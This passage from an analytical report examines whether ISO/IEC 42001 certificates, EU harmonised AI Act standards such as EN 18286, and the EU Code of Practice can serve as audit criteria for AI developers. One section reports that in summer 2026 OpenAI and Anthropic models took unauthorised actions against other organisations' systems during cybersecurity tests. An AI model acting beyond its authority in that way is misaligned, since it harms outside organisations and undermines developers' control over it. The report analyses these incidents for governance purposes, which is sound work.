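Certifiers present the certificate as a checked baseline of good governance. In *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, Manimbo and Sigman (2026) say that a company certifies "a very explicit scope", which includes its role and the AI systems it names. Both work for Schellman, which calls itself the first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier with ANAB accreditation. They also report that a company wins customers more quickly when those customers can verify its governance. Schellman sells certificates, so this claim deserves some caution, but it is plausible because corporate buyers have few other ways to compare how AI suppliers manage their risks.

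Bologa makes a similar case without the commercial interest. She calls the certificate "AI's first global trust mark" because it gives nervous corporate customers evidence that an outside auditor has examined how a company manages AI. She also says it does not guarantee that nobody can misuse Claude or that ChatGPT will always answer accurately.

Anthropic goes further in its announcement, describing the certificate as independent validation that it has a "comprehensive framework" for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, and listing "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the key elements. Schellman's auditors would have had to check that Anthropic has tests and criteria for using them. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum for how rigorous the tests must be, so "rigorous" is Anthropic's own description.

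Critics say the certificate covers processes and shows nothing about whether a system is safe. Bodkin and colleagues add that it does not show whether the people in charge understand what they are approving. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". A manager at such a company could sign a release form on time, leaving a perfect record for the auditor, while having only a vague idea of what the release contains. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors ask the staff responsible for a piece of work to explain it without help from AI. The proposal still needs a trial at a frontier developer.

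Critics are right that a certification audit does not test how dangerous a model is, but it does check somewhat more than whether processes exist. ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to determine whether the management system is effective, whether the company has identified the controls that its risk assessment calls for, and whether it has achieved its objectives. These questions are demanding, although the company still sets the objectives and the risk criteria.

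Even the insurance rules for certifiers separate the management system from the product. ISO/IEC require a certifier to have insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover. The cover is for damage from failures to meet ISO/IEC 42001 during certification, and ISO/IEC state that it is not product liability cover.

For a company buying an AI service, the certificate is decent evidence that the supplier assigns responsibilities, keeps records and mostly follows its own procedures. It is much less useful to a regulator worried about biological weapons, because it doesn't include what the developer tested for or how much risk it accepted.

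### The incidents of summer 2026

In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had taken unauthorised actions against other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both companies' certificates were in the register in July, so the incidents help test what outsiders can learn from certification.

Both scopes probably covered the tests. OpenAI's includes the development of its models, and testing is an ordinary part of development. Anthropic's includes research and development that supports its services, which should cover tests of models it sells or plans to sell. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the incidents concerned models the companies had not deployed publicly. This matters for Anthropic because its scope less clearly includes a model meant only for internal research.

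Even if the tests were in scope, an incident would not necessarily be a nonconformity. It clearly would be if a procedure required staff to isolate a test environment and they did not. If they followed the procedure and it proved inadequate, the auditor would need to check whether the company had identified the risk in its assessment and whether it revised the controls afterwards, as the standard requires when a treatment does not work.

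The incidents show that a developer can hold a valid certificate while its models act outside their authority, so customers should not treat the certificate as evidence that a developer can keep its models under control. The incidents alone do not show that Schellman's audits were poor or that either company failed to meet the standard.

A certifier can respond to an incident by carrying out a special audit outside the normal schedule, reducing the scope of the certificate, or suspending or withdrawing it. The client must report anything that may affect whether its management system still meets the standard, and the certifier must then act "as appropriate".

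Public records do not show whether Schellman reviewed or suspended either certificate. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) includes an ISO/IEC 42001 entry dated 21 October 2025, which was still online about a year later. The entry describes the standard but has no information about audits or the certificate's current status. Schellman could have reviewed the certificate without any public record of it, since it could not disclose the details without Anthropic's consent.

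Anthropic was due a surveillance audit during 2026 in any case. Outsiders cannot tell whether it took place before or after the incidents, or whether the auditors looked at the cybersecurity tests. Anthropic and OpenAI could answer most of these questions by publishing their audit reports, as Microsoft does for Copilot, along with their statements of applicability.

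## How do EU harmonised standards get legal force, and why were the AI standards late?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has commercial value but no special status in EU law. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support a particular law, can gain such a status. Once the Commission cites one in the *Official Journal of the European Union*, where the EU publishes its laws, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity").

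Since 1985, EU legislators have put broad requirements in the law and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act, for example, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system (the company that puts it on the market) to reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level. High-risk systems are those intended for a regulated category of use, such as recruitment or law enforcement. The Act doesn't define "acceptable", so a standard has to explain how to judge it.

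### From request to citation

The Commission first drafts a request that names the legal requirements the standards must cover and sets a deadline. It consults the standards bodies, and EU governments must approve the text. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) says the bodies can refuse a request but usually accept, even when they doubt they can meet the deadline. Two of them, CEN and CENELEC, accepted the request for the AI Act. They had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

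National standards bodies appoint the experts who write the drafts. CEN and CENELEC do not pay these experts. They must keep working drafts confidential and reach consensus before a draft can move on. European Commission officials attend as observers to explain the law, but they cannot vote and do not write the text. In its February 2026 reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the Commission said that seven of its officials were registered with JTC 21.

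A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where national bodies collect comments in their own countries and vote on it. The comments often conflict, and the experts have to find a compromise or reject some of them. They can also drop a disputed passage, so a standard may cover less than the Commission requested. The national bodies then hold a formal vote on the revised text. If they approve it, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, usually for sale.

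The Commission then checks whether the published standard meets the request and fits the law. For many laws it hires consultants to do this, but for the AI Act it uses its own AI Office, with help from its in-house research centre. The assessment checklist covers whether the requirements leave room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce the tests. Both criteria resemble the reliability characteristic in assurance work. Under the checklist, requirements on a product's properties are preferable to requirements on a company's competence or resources, a preference that a quality management standard can hardly satisfy.

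If the result is good enough, the Commission adopts an implementing decision that cites the standard in the Official Journal. Member states or the European Parliament can still object formally, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What the presumption does

Article 40 of the AI Act creates the presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains in its guide to the standards that this presumption puts the burden on public authorities to disprove conformity. For example, if a company sells software that ranks job applicants and follows a cited standard on human oversight, a regulator who thinks the oversight is inadequate has to show why. Standards are voluntary, so a competitor that ignores the standard can still comply with the law, but it has to demonstrate that it does.

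Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act, and the presumption of conformity covers only the articles listed there. Article 40 also allows for standards on general-purpose models, but the Commission has so far requested standards only for high-risk systems.

The 2025 request leaves unclear whether a harmonised standard can give a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on the provider's quality management system. In a recital, the European Commission describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which deal with the AI system itself. Yet the Commission evidently thinks a suitable standard could also give one for Article 17, since it assessed ISO/IEC 42001 for that role and rejected it because the standard has a different concept of risk and a different purpose.

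Article 40's legal presumption concerns the position of a company that has met the criteria, whereas the IAASB's presumption of suitability is about the quality of the criteria themselves.

### Common specifications

Article 41 lets the Commission write the technical rules itself, as "common specifications", if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver a text that departs from the request or deals inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard for the relevant requirements, and no prospect of one within a reasonable time.

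Following a common specification gives a provider the same presumption of conformity. Not following one is riskier than not following a standard, because the provider must then justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. When the Commission later cites a standard that covers the same requirements, it must repeal the specification.

The Commission has not used this power for the AI Act. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to, although it was worried about the delay and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It explained that it valued consensus between industry and society, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. A shortage of experts may also have contributed, since writing specifications would take much the same expertise as writing standards.

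### Missed deadlines

The Commission adopted its first request for AI standards on 22 May 2023, while the AI Act was still a proposal, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. The Act's final text appeared on 12 July 2024, less than ten months before the standards were due. In September 2024, JTC 21 reported as a milestone that all its projects for the request had reached the drafting stage.

The committee's chair told the media in August 2024 that the standards would take until the end of 2025. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, structure, scope and how they fitted together. Missing the April deadline had no automatic consequences because the request stayed in force. By May, according to media reports that Pouget and colleagues cite, JTC 21's internal timeline put most of the standards after August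 2026, and the first batch would cover only part of what the law required.

In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that matched the final Act. A paper from the Council of the EU gives the new deadline as August 2026, the month when the first high-risk duties were due to apply. Even if the standards had arrived on time, companies would have had almost no time to prepare. Pouget and colleagues suggest that providers need the standards about a year in advance.

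### The October 2025 shortcut

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met on 14–16 October 2025 and agreed what they called an exceptional package of measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its public enquiry would skip the formal vote. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

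Skipping the formal vote gives experts less reason to take national comments seriously. Normally, if they reject a country's comments, that country may vote "no" in the formal vote. Under the shortcut, a national body votes only once, before it knows what will happen to its comments. JTC 21 will deal with those comments in the next version of the standard, so the Commission could be asked to cite a text with known faults. The standards bodies had told the Ombudsman that their own rules describe a public enquiry followed by a formal vote.

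The small drafting group is easier to defend. CEN and CENELEC say they will send each draft to the relevant working group for information and final comments before the enquiry, which remains open to everyone. But a working group has less influence when it comments on a finished draft than when it writes the draft itself. Experts who were already active are also more likely to have employers who pay for their time, although CEN and CENELEC say they consulted the organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment.

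The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that Commission officials supported the decision and welcomed the boards' efforts to speed things up.

### The first standard and the postponement

EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the furthest ahead. Its public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18286*. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that the standard was approved in June 2026 and that ANEC, the consumer organisation in the process, contributed from the beginning.

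CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286 on 30 July. The Commission cited the standard in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which the regulatory database Digital Policy Alert dates to 14 October 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) says that providers who implement the standard will benefit from a presumption of conformity with Article 17.

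By then the EU had postponed the duties that the standards were meant to support. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, states in its preamble that late standards and late preparations by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

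| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply whether or not the remaining standards are ready. Providers that want to use EN 18286 have more than a year between the standard's citation and the first of these dates, but they may have much less time with the other standards.

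### Where the other standards stand

The Commission requested standards in ten areas, and only one of them had a cited standard when EN 18286 reached the Official Journal.

| Requested area | Article of the AI Act | Standard cited by 14 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | None |
| Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | None |
| Record keeping through logs | 12 | None |
| Transparency and information for users | 13 | None |
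| Human oversight | 14 | None |
| Accuracy | 15 | None |
| Robustness | 15 | None |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | None |
| Quality management system | 17 | EN 18286:2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | None |

CEN and CENELEC aimed to publish the whole set by the end of 2026. The Commission assesses standards after publication, and its assessment of EN 18286 took about three months. A standard published in December 2026 would therefore probably reach the Official Journal in spring 2027 at the earliest, and later if the Commission finds faults.

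Outsiders have trouble following individual drafts. CEN and CENELEC publish a work programme online, but Pouget and colleagues warn that the two bodies update it irregularly and that its dates may not match the committee's confidential plans.

For an auditor, the most important gap is the lack of a cited standard for risk management (Article 9). EN 18286 can help show that a provider has a quality system, but the provider still has no official method for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

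### Why drafting took so long

Commission officials mainly blame the delay on a shortage of technical expertise, according to the ETUC's newsletter. This is plausible because experts or their employers bear the cost of their time and travel, and national bodies typically charge a fee to join their committees. Many respondents to the Commission's consultation on the standards system wanted more funding for academics and other participants from outside industry.

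Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, gives three causes for the delay. First, the standards are complex and the organisations that write them have limited resources. Second, JTC 21 is one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, so consensus takes time. Third, the Commission asked for standards in areas with no established practice to write down.

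The last cause is probably the hardest to fix with money. Food scientists can say how much lead is tolerable in a given food, and a laboratory can test for it. Pouget and colleagues doubt that AI experts could set similar limits, because the Act covers so many kinds of system and the field lacks decades of experience with them. They expect the standards to rely instead on expert judgement, for instance about who should decide whether a risk is acceptable.

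The timing of the first request added to the delay because drafters spent more than a year working from a proposal that legislators were still changing. The Commission's review in February 2025 was useful, but it came less than three months before the deadline.

Standards have been late in other fields too. Leon Smith reports that a European cement standard has been under revision for over a decade. Before the EU had harmonised standards for the cybersecurity of radio equipment, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessment. The EU had seen enough such delays to know that the AI timetable was unrealistic.

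### Who can read the standards

Standards bodies earn money by selling standards, which limits public access to documents that can have legal effects. In 2016 the EU Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, later asked the Commission for copies of several harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused. On 5 March 2024, in case C-588/21 P, the Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because people must be able to read the law.

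The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, but it considers a standard part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it. Anyone should therefore have been able to request EN 18286 from the Commission since 14 October 2026, even though CEN and CENELEC's members sell it. The other AI standards will stay behind a paywall until the Commission cites them. The ruling makes cited standards considerably better audit criteria than ISO/IEC 42001, because readers of an audit report can find out for free what the company had to do.

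The ruling's effect on the standards bodies' income is less clear. CEN and CENELEC told the Ombudsman that their sales and copyright policy still applies in principle, subject to the Court's decision.

### Who writes them, and the Ombudsman's inquiry

The Court did not decide whether the public may see how a standard was developed. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, thinks the public should be able to. Euronews (2025) reported in January that, by the group's count, 78 of JTC 21's 143 members (55%) worked for companies or consultancies and only 9% represented civil society.

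The Commission points to a survey by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The two results may not conflict as much as they seem to, because an "independent" expert could also be a consultant. Outsiders can't check this because the survey results are on an internal platform, and the platform's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. Participants also agree not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

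The Commission's defence of industry's role is partly convincing. Companies have much of the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on quality management and risk management. But the AI standards also affect fundamental rights, such as protection from discrimination, and engineers have no special authority over those. Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance* that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret these rights. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that this was a new challenge for harmonised standards, but maintained that it was not responsible for their content.

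Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 (Anjinho, 2025).

The Commission replied that minutes and drafts are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, because those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI systems. This is a fair objection to banning conflicted experts, but a much weaker one to publishing their names and employers. On publication, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's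 business model.

In April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* welcomed the Commission's cooperation but noted that the Court had left open the question of agendas, minutes and membership lists. Anjinho, the Ombudsman, wanted to know what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness. On 27 November, she asked the Commission to raise the matter with the organisations that write the standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

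The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply. If the Commission complied anyway, auditors would benefit as well as campaigners, because minutes can show what the drafters of an ambiguous clause meant. Two auditors who have read the minutes are more likely to reach the same finding.

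## What does EN 18286 cover, and does it reach frontier models?

EN 18286, the first AI Act standard the Commission cited, covers quality management systems, meaning the policies, procedures and records through which a company controls how it makes its products. Article 17 of the Act requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have one. CEN-CENELEC present the standard as part of a suite for high-risk AI, so it is mostly not relevant to frontier models, although a frontier developer can also be a provider of high-risk systems.

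### What a provider must do

The public draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), equates quality with compliance with all the AI Act requirements that apply to providers. In ISO's general vocabulary, quality is the degree to which a product meets the requirements of customers and other interested parties. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, remarks that the draft's definition surprises many people who are new to regulatory quality systems. The definition helps auditors because it ties the whole system to a public law. Under it, a recruitment tool that unlawfully rejects older applicants cannot be a quality product, even if it satisfies employers.

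Article 17(1) lists 13 elements that the quality management system must include. The provider needs a written strategy for complying with the Act and procedures for design, testing, data, risk management and record keeping. It must also plan how to monitor its products after release, report serious incidents, deal with authorities, secure its supplies, and hold managers and staff accountable.

*EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026) divides the standard into two layers. One covers the organisation, including its leadership, planning, staff competence and reviews, and the other covers each AI system from inception to retirement. A provider can write one set of procedures for the whole company, but it needs evidence for every system in scope. All three authors work for the British Standards Institution (BSI). They presented their slides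 nine days before CEN and CENELEC announced the standard's publication, so some clause numbers may differ from the final text.

Suppose Tarn, the invented chatbot developer, also sells a product called Tarn Hire that ranks job applicants. An auditor could pick Tarn Hire and follow its file from start to finish, looking for the legal requirements Tarn identified, the design decisions that followed, the tests it ran and when, and the complaints it received after release. If Tarn has excellent testing procedures but no test records for Tarn Hire, the auditor can record a nonconformity.

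Leon Smith points out that the drafters could not let providers choose from a list of controls, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, because the rules for harmonised standards bar arbitrary decisions by the provider. Tarn therefore cannot use its own risk assessment to justify leaving out incident reporting.

The draft still leaves providers some discretion, since it allows for their size and a standard for every sector can hardly set a pass mark for each product. Naderi and colleagues also stress that EN 18286 is neither a risk management system nor a procedure for assessing a product's conformity. An auditor using the standard can establish that Tarn tested its product against criteria Tarn had set in advance, but would need another source to judge whether those criteria were strict enough.

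### What Annex ZA covers

In EN 18286, the annex that limits the presumption of conformity is Annex ZA. The table shows the provisions closest to the standard's subject.

| Provision | What it does | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 17(1) | Requires a documented quality management system with the 13 elements | Yes |
| Article 11(1), first sentence | Requires technical documentation before release, and requires the provider to keep it up to date | Yes |
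| Rest of Article 11(1) | Sets out what the documentation must show and contain | No |
| Article 17(2) | Makes implementation proportionate to the provider's size | No |
| Article 17(3) | Lets providers build the system into one they already have under sector rules | No |
| Article 17(4) | Treats banks as meeting most of the duty if they follow financial governance rules | No |

The gaps in coverage of Article 17 matter little because paragraphs 2 to 4 mainly adjust the duty for particular kinds of provider and add no new elements to the quality management system.

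The gap in Article 11 is more important. Tarn can use the standard to show that it wrote its documentation on time and updates it, but not that the documentation contains what the law requires. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), to cover Article 11 fully across the standards, particularly in the one on quality management. Other standards may still fill the gap. Until one does, providers have to work from the Act's list of required contents.

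Annex ZA also warns that using the standard does not meet every requirement of the Act. This is partly because, under the Commission's drafting rules, a clause that only refers to another standard may not claim to cover the legal requirements that the other standard addresses. EN 18286 can oblige a provider to include risk management in its quality system, but the presumption of conformity with Article 9, on risk management, has to come from a different standard. A company that says it "complies with the AI Act" because it follows EN 18286 is therefore claiming too much.

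### Comparison with ISO/IEC 42001

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that ISO/IEC 42001 helps companies set up an AI management system, but that its goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system in the Act. However, the Commission's standardisation request allowed CEN and CENELEC to base the European standards on ISO or IEC texts wherever these were compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and obligations.

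The AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 differ most clearly in how they define risk. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, while ISO/IEC 42001 also counts commercial opportunities.

The table compares the two standards on the elements where they differ most.

| Element | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance strategy | The AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements | A written strategy for the AI Act, including conformity assessment and changes to systems |
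| Testing | The company chooses tests and criteria under controls that it can exclude with a justification | Design, verification and validation for each AI system |
| Data management | Five controls that the company can exclude with a justification | Required procedures, from collecting data to retaining it |
| Monitoring after release | Evaluation of the management system, plus an excludable control on monitoring systems in use | A required process for monitoring each system on the market |
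| Serious incidents | An excludable control on planning how to tell users | Required procedures for reporting to authorities |
| Contact with authorities | No dedicated procedure | Required procedures for contact with regulators and notified bodies, the outside assessors that governments designate |

Incident reporting is probably the biggest improvement over ISO/IEC 42001 for an auditor. Under Article 73, a provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and sooner in the most serious cases. The auditor can check this by comparing the date the provider became aware of the incident with the date of the report. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company that tells no authority about an incident has not necessarily broken any clause.

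Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap between the standards as high for leadership, planning, support, document control and performance evaluation, and weakest for controls on individual products. If this is correct, Anthropic and OpenAI, which hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, already have much of the organisational system in place but would still need evidence for each product.

BSI's comparison is a little harsh on ISO/IEC 42001. It shows no coverage of serious incidents, although Annex A has the control on telling users about incidents. BSI also has a commercial interest, since it sells standards, training, certification and AI testing. In one slide, it tells customers that any provider or deployer (user) of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment. But Leon Smith explains that most providers can assess themselves under the Act's "internal control" procedure, and that outside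 assessors are mainly for biometric identification and for products such as medical devices. The comparison still holds up well, because anyone can check most of it against Article 17.

### What the pending standards would add

EN 18286 is meant to work with other standards that CEN and CENELEC have not finished. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes a planned report on how the standards fit together. The report will be for organisations that provide high-risk systems and will contain no requirements.

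The Commission's request and the articles it refers to are a better guide to the eventual content than the draft titles.

| Draft | What the standard must cover |
|---|---|
| EN 18228, risk management | A continuous process for finding, evaluating and reducing risks throughout a system's life |
| EN 18284, datasets | Governance and quality of the data used for training, validation and testing |
| EN 18229-1, logging | Automatic records of events, so that people can trace what a system did |
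| EN 18229-2, accuracy and robustness | Measured and declared accuracy, and resilience to errors and faults |
| EN 18282, cybersecurity | Protection against attacks such as tampering with training data |

The part numbering of EN 18229 is uncertain. BSI puts logging, transparency and human oversight in part 1, and accuracy and robustness in part 2. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists transparency as part 2 and human oversight as part 3, and does not assign accuracy and robustness to a part. Both documents date from July 2026. Until the standards are published, an auditor should identify each part by its subject, not its number.

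EN 18228 would probably add the most. Article 9 requires a provider to consider the risks from a system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, reduce them to an acceptable level, and test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand. An auditor of Tarn's biology tests would want such thresholds, but they must be appropriate to the system's intended purpose. For Tarn Hire, a threshold might limit how often it wrongly rejects qualified applicants. The standard could make the choice of threshold much less arbitrary, or it could leave the choice to the provider and require a written reason.

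In the request, accuracy means a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, and statistical accuracy is only one way to measure this. Providers must choose suitable metrics, declare the level their system reaches, and measure it reliably. A declared level is a good criterion because a second auditor can repeat the measurement. This criterion suits a system with a definite task much better than a chatbot that people use for many different tasks.

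Datasets raise the same difficulty. Article 10 requires data that are relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the intended purpose. An auditor can ask whether Tarn Hire's data include enough older applicants. A representative dataset is much harder to define for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

Logging is easier to transfer, because records of what a system did would help investigate a frontier model's behaviour as much as a recruitment tool's, and they can show whether a safeguard worked. But EN 18229-1 will set out which events matter for high-risk uses, and it may miss those that matter when a model acts autonomously.

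### When is a frontier developer also a high-risk provider?

The AI Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. Chapter III contains the duties for high-risk systems. Chapter V contains the duties for general-purpose models, with additional duties for the most capable ones, which the Act classes as models with systemic risk. A model becomes part of a system when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface.

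Whether an AI system is high-risk depends mostly on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A system qualifies if it is intended for a listed use, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring or law enforcement, or if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs third-party assessment under other EU laws. A system for a listed use can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task.

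Neither route to high-risk classification depends on how capable the model is. A simple program that ranks job applicants is usually high-risk, but being able to plan a cyberattack does not by itself make a model high-risk. Chapter V deals with dangers that come from a model's capabilities.

The table applies these rules to Tarn.

| Situation | Provider of a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Tarn sells access to its model for general use | Nobody |
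| Tarn sells Tarn Hire, built on the same model | Tarn |
| Tarn builds a tool to rank its own job applicants and never sells it | Tarn |
| A recruitment firm builds its own ranking product on Tarn's model | The recruitment firm |
| An employer repurposes Tarn's general chatbot to rank applicants | The employer |
| Tarn uses an unreleased model to speed up its own AI research | Nobody |

In the third case, the Act applies because it also covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. The draft of EN 18286 gives a system developed and deployed in-house as an example. In the fourth case, the recruitment firm's quality system would have to cover Tarn as a supplier, since the draft has a section on supply chains, but Tarn itself would not need to follow the standard.

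The fifth case falls under Article 25, which transfers the provider's duties to anyone who changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk. Tarn must then cooperate with the new provider and supply information, unless it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its chatbot into a high-risk system. A frontier developer can therefore largely avoid Chapter III by prohibiting such uses in its terms. The prohibition would protect it less if its sales staff promoted the chatbot to employers as a way to choose between applicants, because sales material counts towards the intended purpose.

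A developer that provides a high-risk system has duties under both chapters, but EN 18286 helps only with those that concern the system. An auditor of Tarn Hire would have good reason to look for discrimination, but much less reason to ask whether the underlying model can help someone culture a pathogen, and the standard would give them no threshold for judging the answer. The audit would not cover the sixth case, research inside the company.

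### Could a frontier developer use it anyway?

A developer can apply EN 18286 to a general chatbot. The draft's introduction seems to support this, since it describes the text as suitable for providers of AI systems "irrespective of size, nature or location". According to Naderi and colleagues, however, the later draft has a note interpreting "provider" as a provider of high-risk systems.

Naderi and colleagues went through the clauses of EN 18286 to see which still work for providers without high-risk systems. They judged about 47% fully assessable and 37% workable with some reinterpretation. The remaining 16%, including most of the compliance strategy, lose their content because they depend on duties that only high-risk providers have. Naderi and colleagues conclude that the standard can be a useful management tool for providers without high-risk systems, but not a way to show conformity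 with the law. They add that certifying "quality" would certify almost nothing unless the company declared what it was complying with. This caution is to BSI's credit, since it could earn money from such certificates. The percentages are BSI's own judgement, and another reader might sort the clauses differently.

A frontier developer could declare its own safety framework as the baseline. The auditor would use the standard's procedures for testing, documentation and changes to check whether the company followed its framework for each model. This audit would be more demanding than one under ISO/IEC 42001, because the company would need evidence for each model and could not drop inconvenient controls. But the company would still have set the thresholds itself, and it would gain no presumption of conformity with Chapter V.

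### Has the Commission asked for standards on models?

Article 40 of the Act allows for such standards. It requires the Commission's requests to cover the high-risk requirements and, "as applicable", the duties in Chapter V (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). The phrase "as applicable" gives the Commission considerable discretion over whether and when to request standards for those duties. The Act also requires the Commission to request work on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models, but none of the ten areas in the 2025 request covers this.

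Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported on 10 November 2025 that the Commission wanted to test the Code of Practice first and learn from its implementation. He warned that companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030, and that changes in technology or regulation could make the standards less relevant by then. His date is plausible because nearly 41 months passed between the Commission's first request for AI standards and the citation of EN 18286. At the same pace, a request in January 2027 would lead to a cited standard in about June 2030.

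The Commission does not appear to have changed its position by late 2026. In May, its FAQ still described the standards under development as specific to high-risk systems. Luxembourg's July data sheet names 17 of the 35 standards and reports that JTC 21 was developing, and none of the 17 is about general-purpose models. This is weaker evidence than the FAQ because the list is incomplete. If the Commission decides to act, it will need a new or amended request, because the current one covers only high-risk systems and expires on 28 February 2027.

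CEN and CENELEC could in principle start such work without a request. However, the ETUC newsletter reports that their technical board decided on 30 September 2025 to postpone new AI projects outside the Commission's request until the public enquiry was over, even though it accepted that some met a market need. The closest project on the Luxembourg list is guidance that ISO and IEC are developing on addressing risks in generative AI systems, but guidance contains no requirements that an auditor could enforce.

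Waiting to write a standard has some advantages. Many tests for dangerous capabilities are still experimental, and a standard written now could keep weak ones in use for years. The Commission's 2025 request defines the "state of the art" as what people in the field accept as good practice, which need not include experimental research. Meanwhile, frontier developers have no harmonised standard to follow for their models, and auditors have no European standard to audit them against. The Code is the only EU text that sets out in detail how developers can meet their Chapter V duties, but it does not carry a presumption of conformity, which the Commission describes as unique to harmonised standards.

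## Can the EU Code of Practice be audited against?

Unlike most standards, the Code of Practice is free to read. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern every provider of a general-purpose model, while the Safety and Security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations).

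The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text and a statement by the chairs who led the drafting. The chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the training threshold within a few years.

The chapter contains ten commitments, each with one or more specific measures. Companies that sign it ("signatories") must assess four specified systemic risks for every model it covers:

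- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or more damaging
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks on targets such as critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. They must include terrorist misuse in their list of risks, which ISO/IEC 42001 arguably does not require.

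The Code's glossary defines some of the vaguer words. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as best, so the companies under audit help set that benchmark. "State of the art" goes beyond best practice, to the forefront of research, governance and technology. The Commission's request for harmonised standards uses "state of the art" to mean accepted good practice, so an auditor should not apply one text's definition to the other.

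### The framework and the risk analysis (Commitments 1 to 3)

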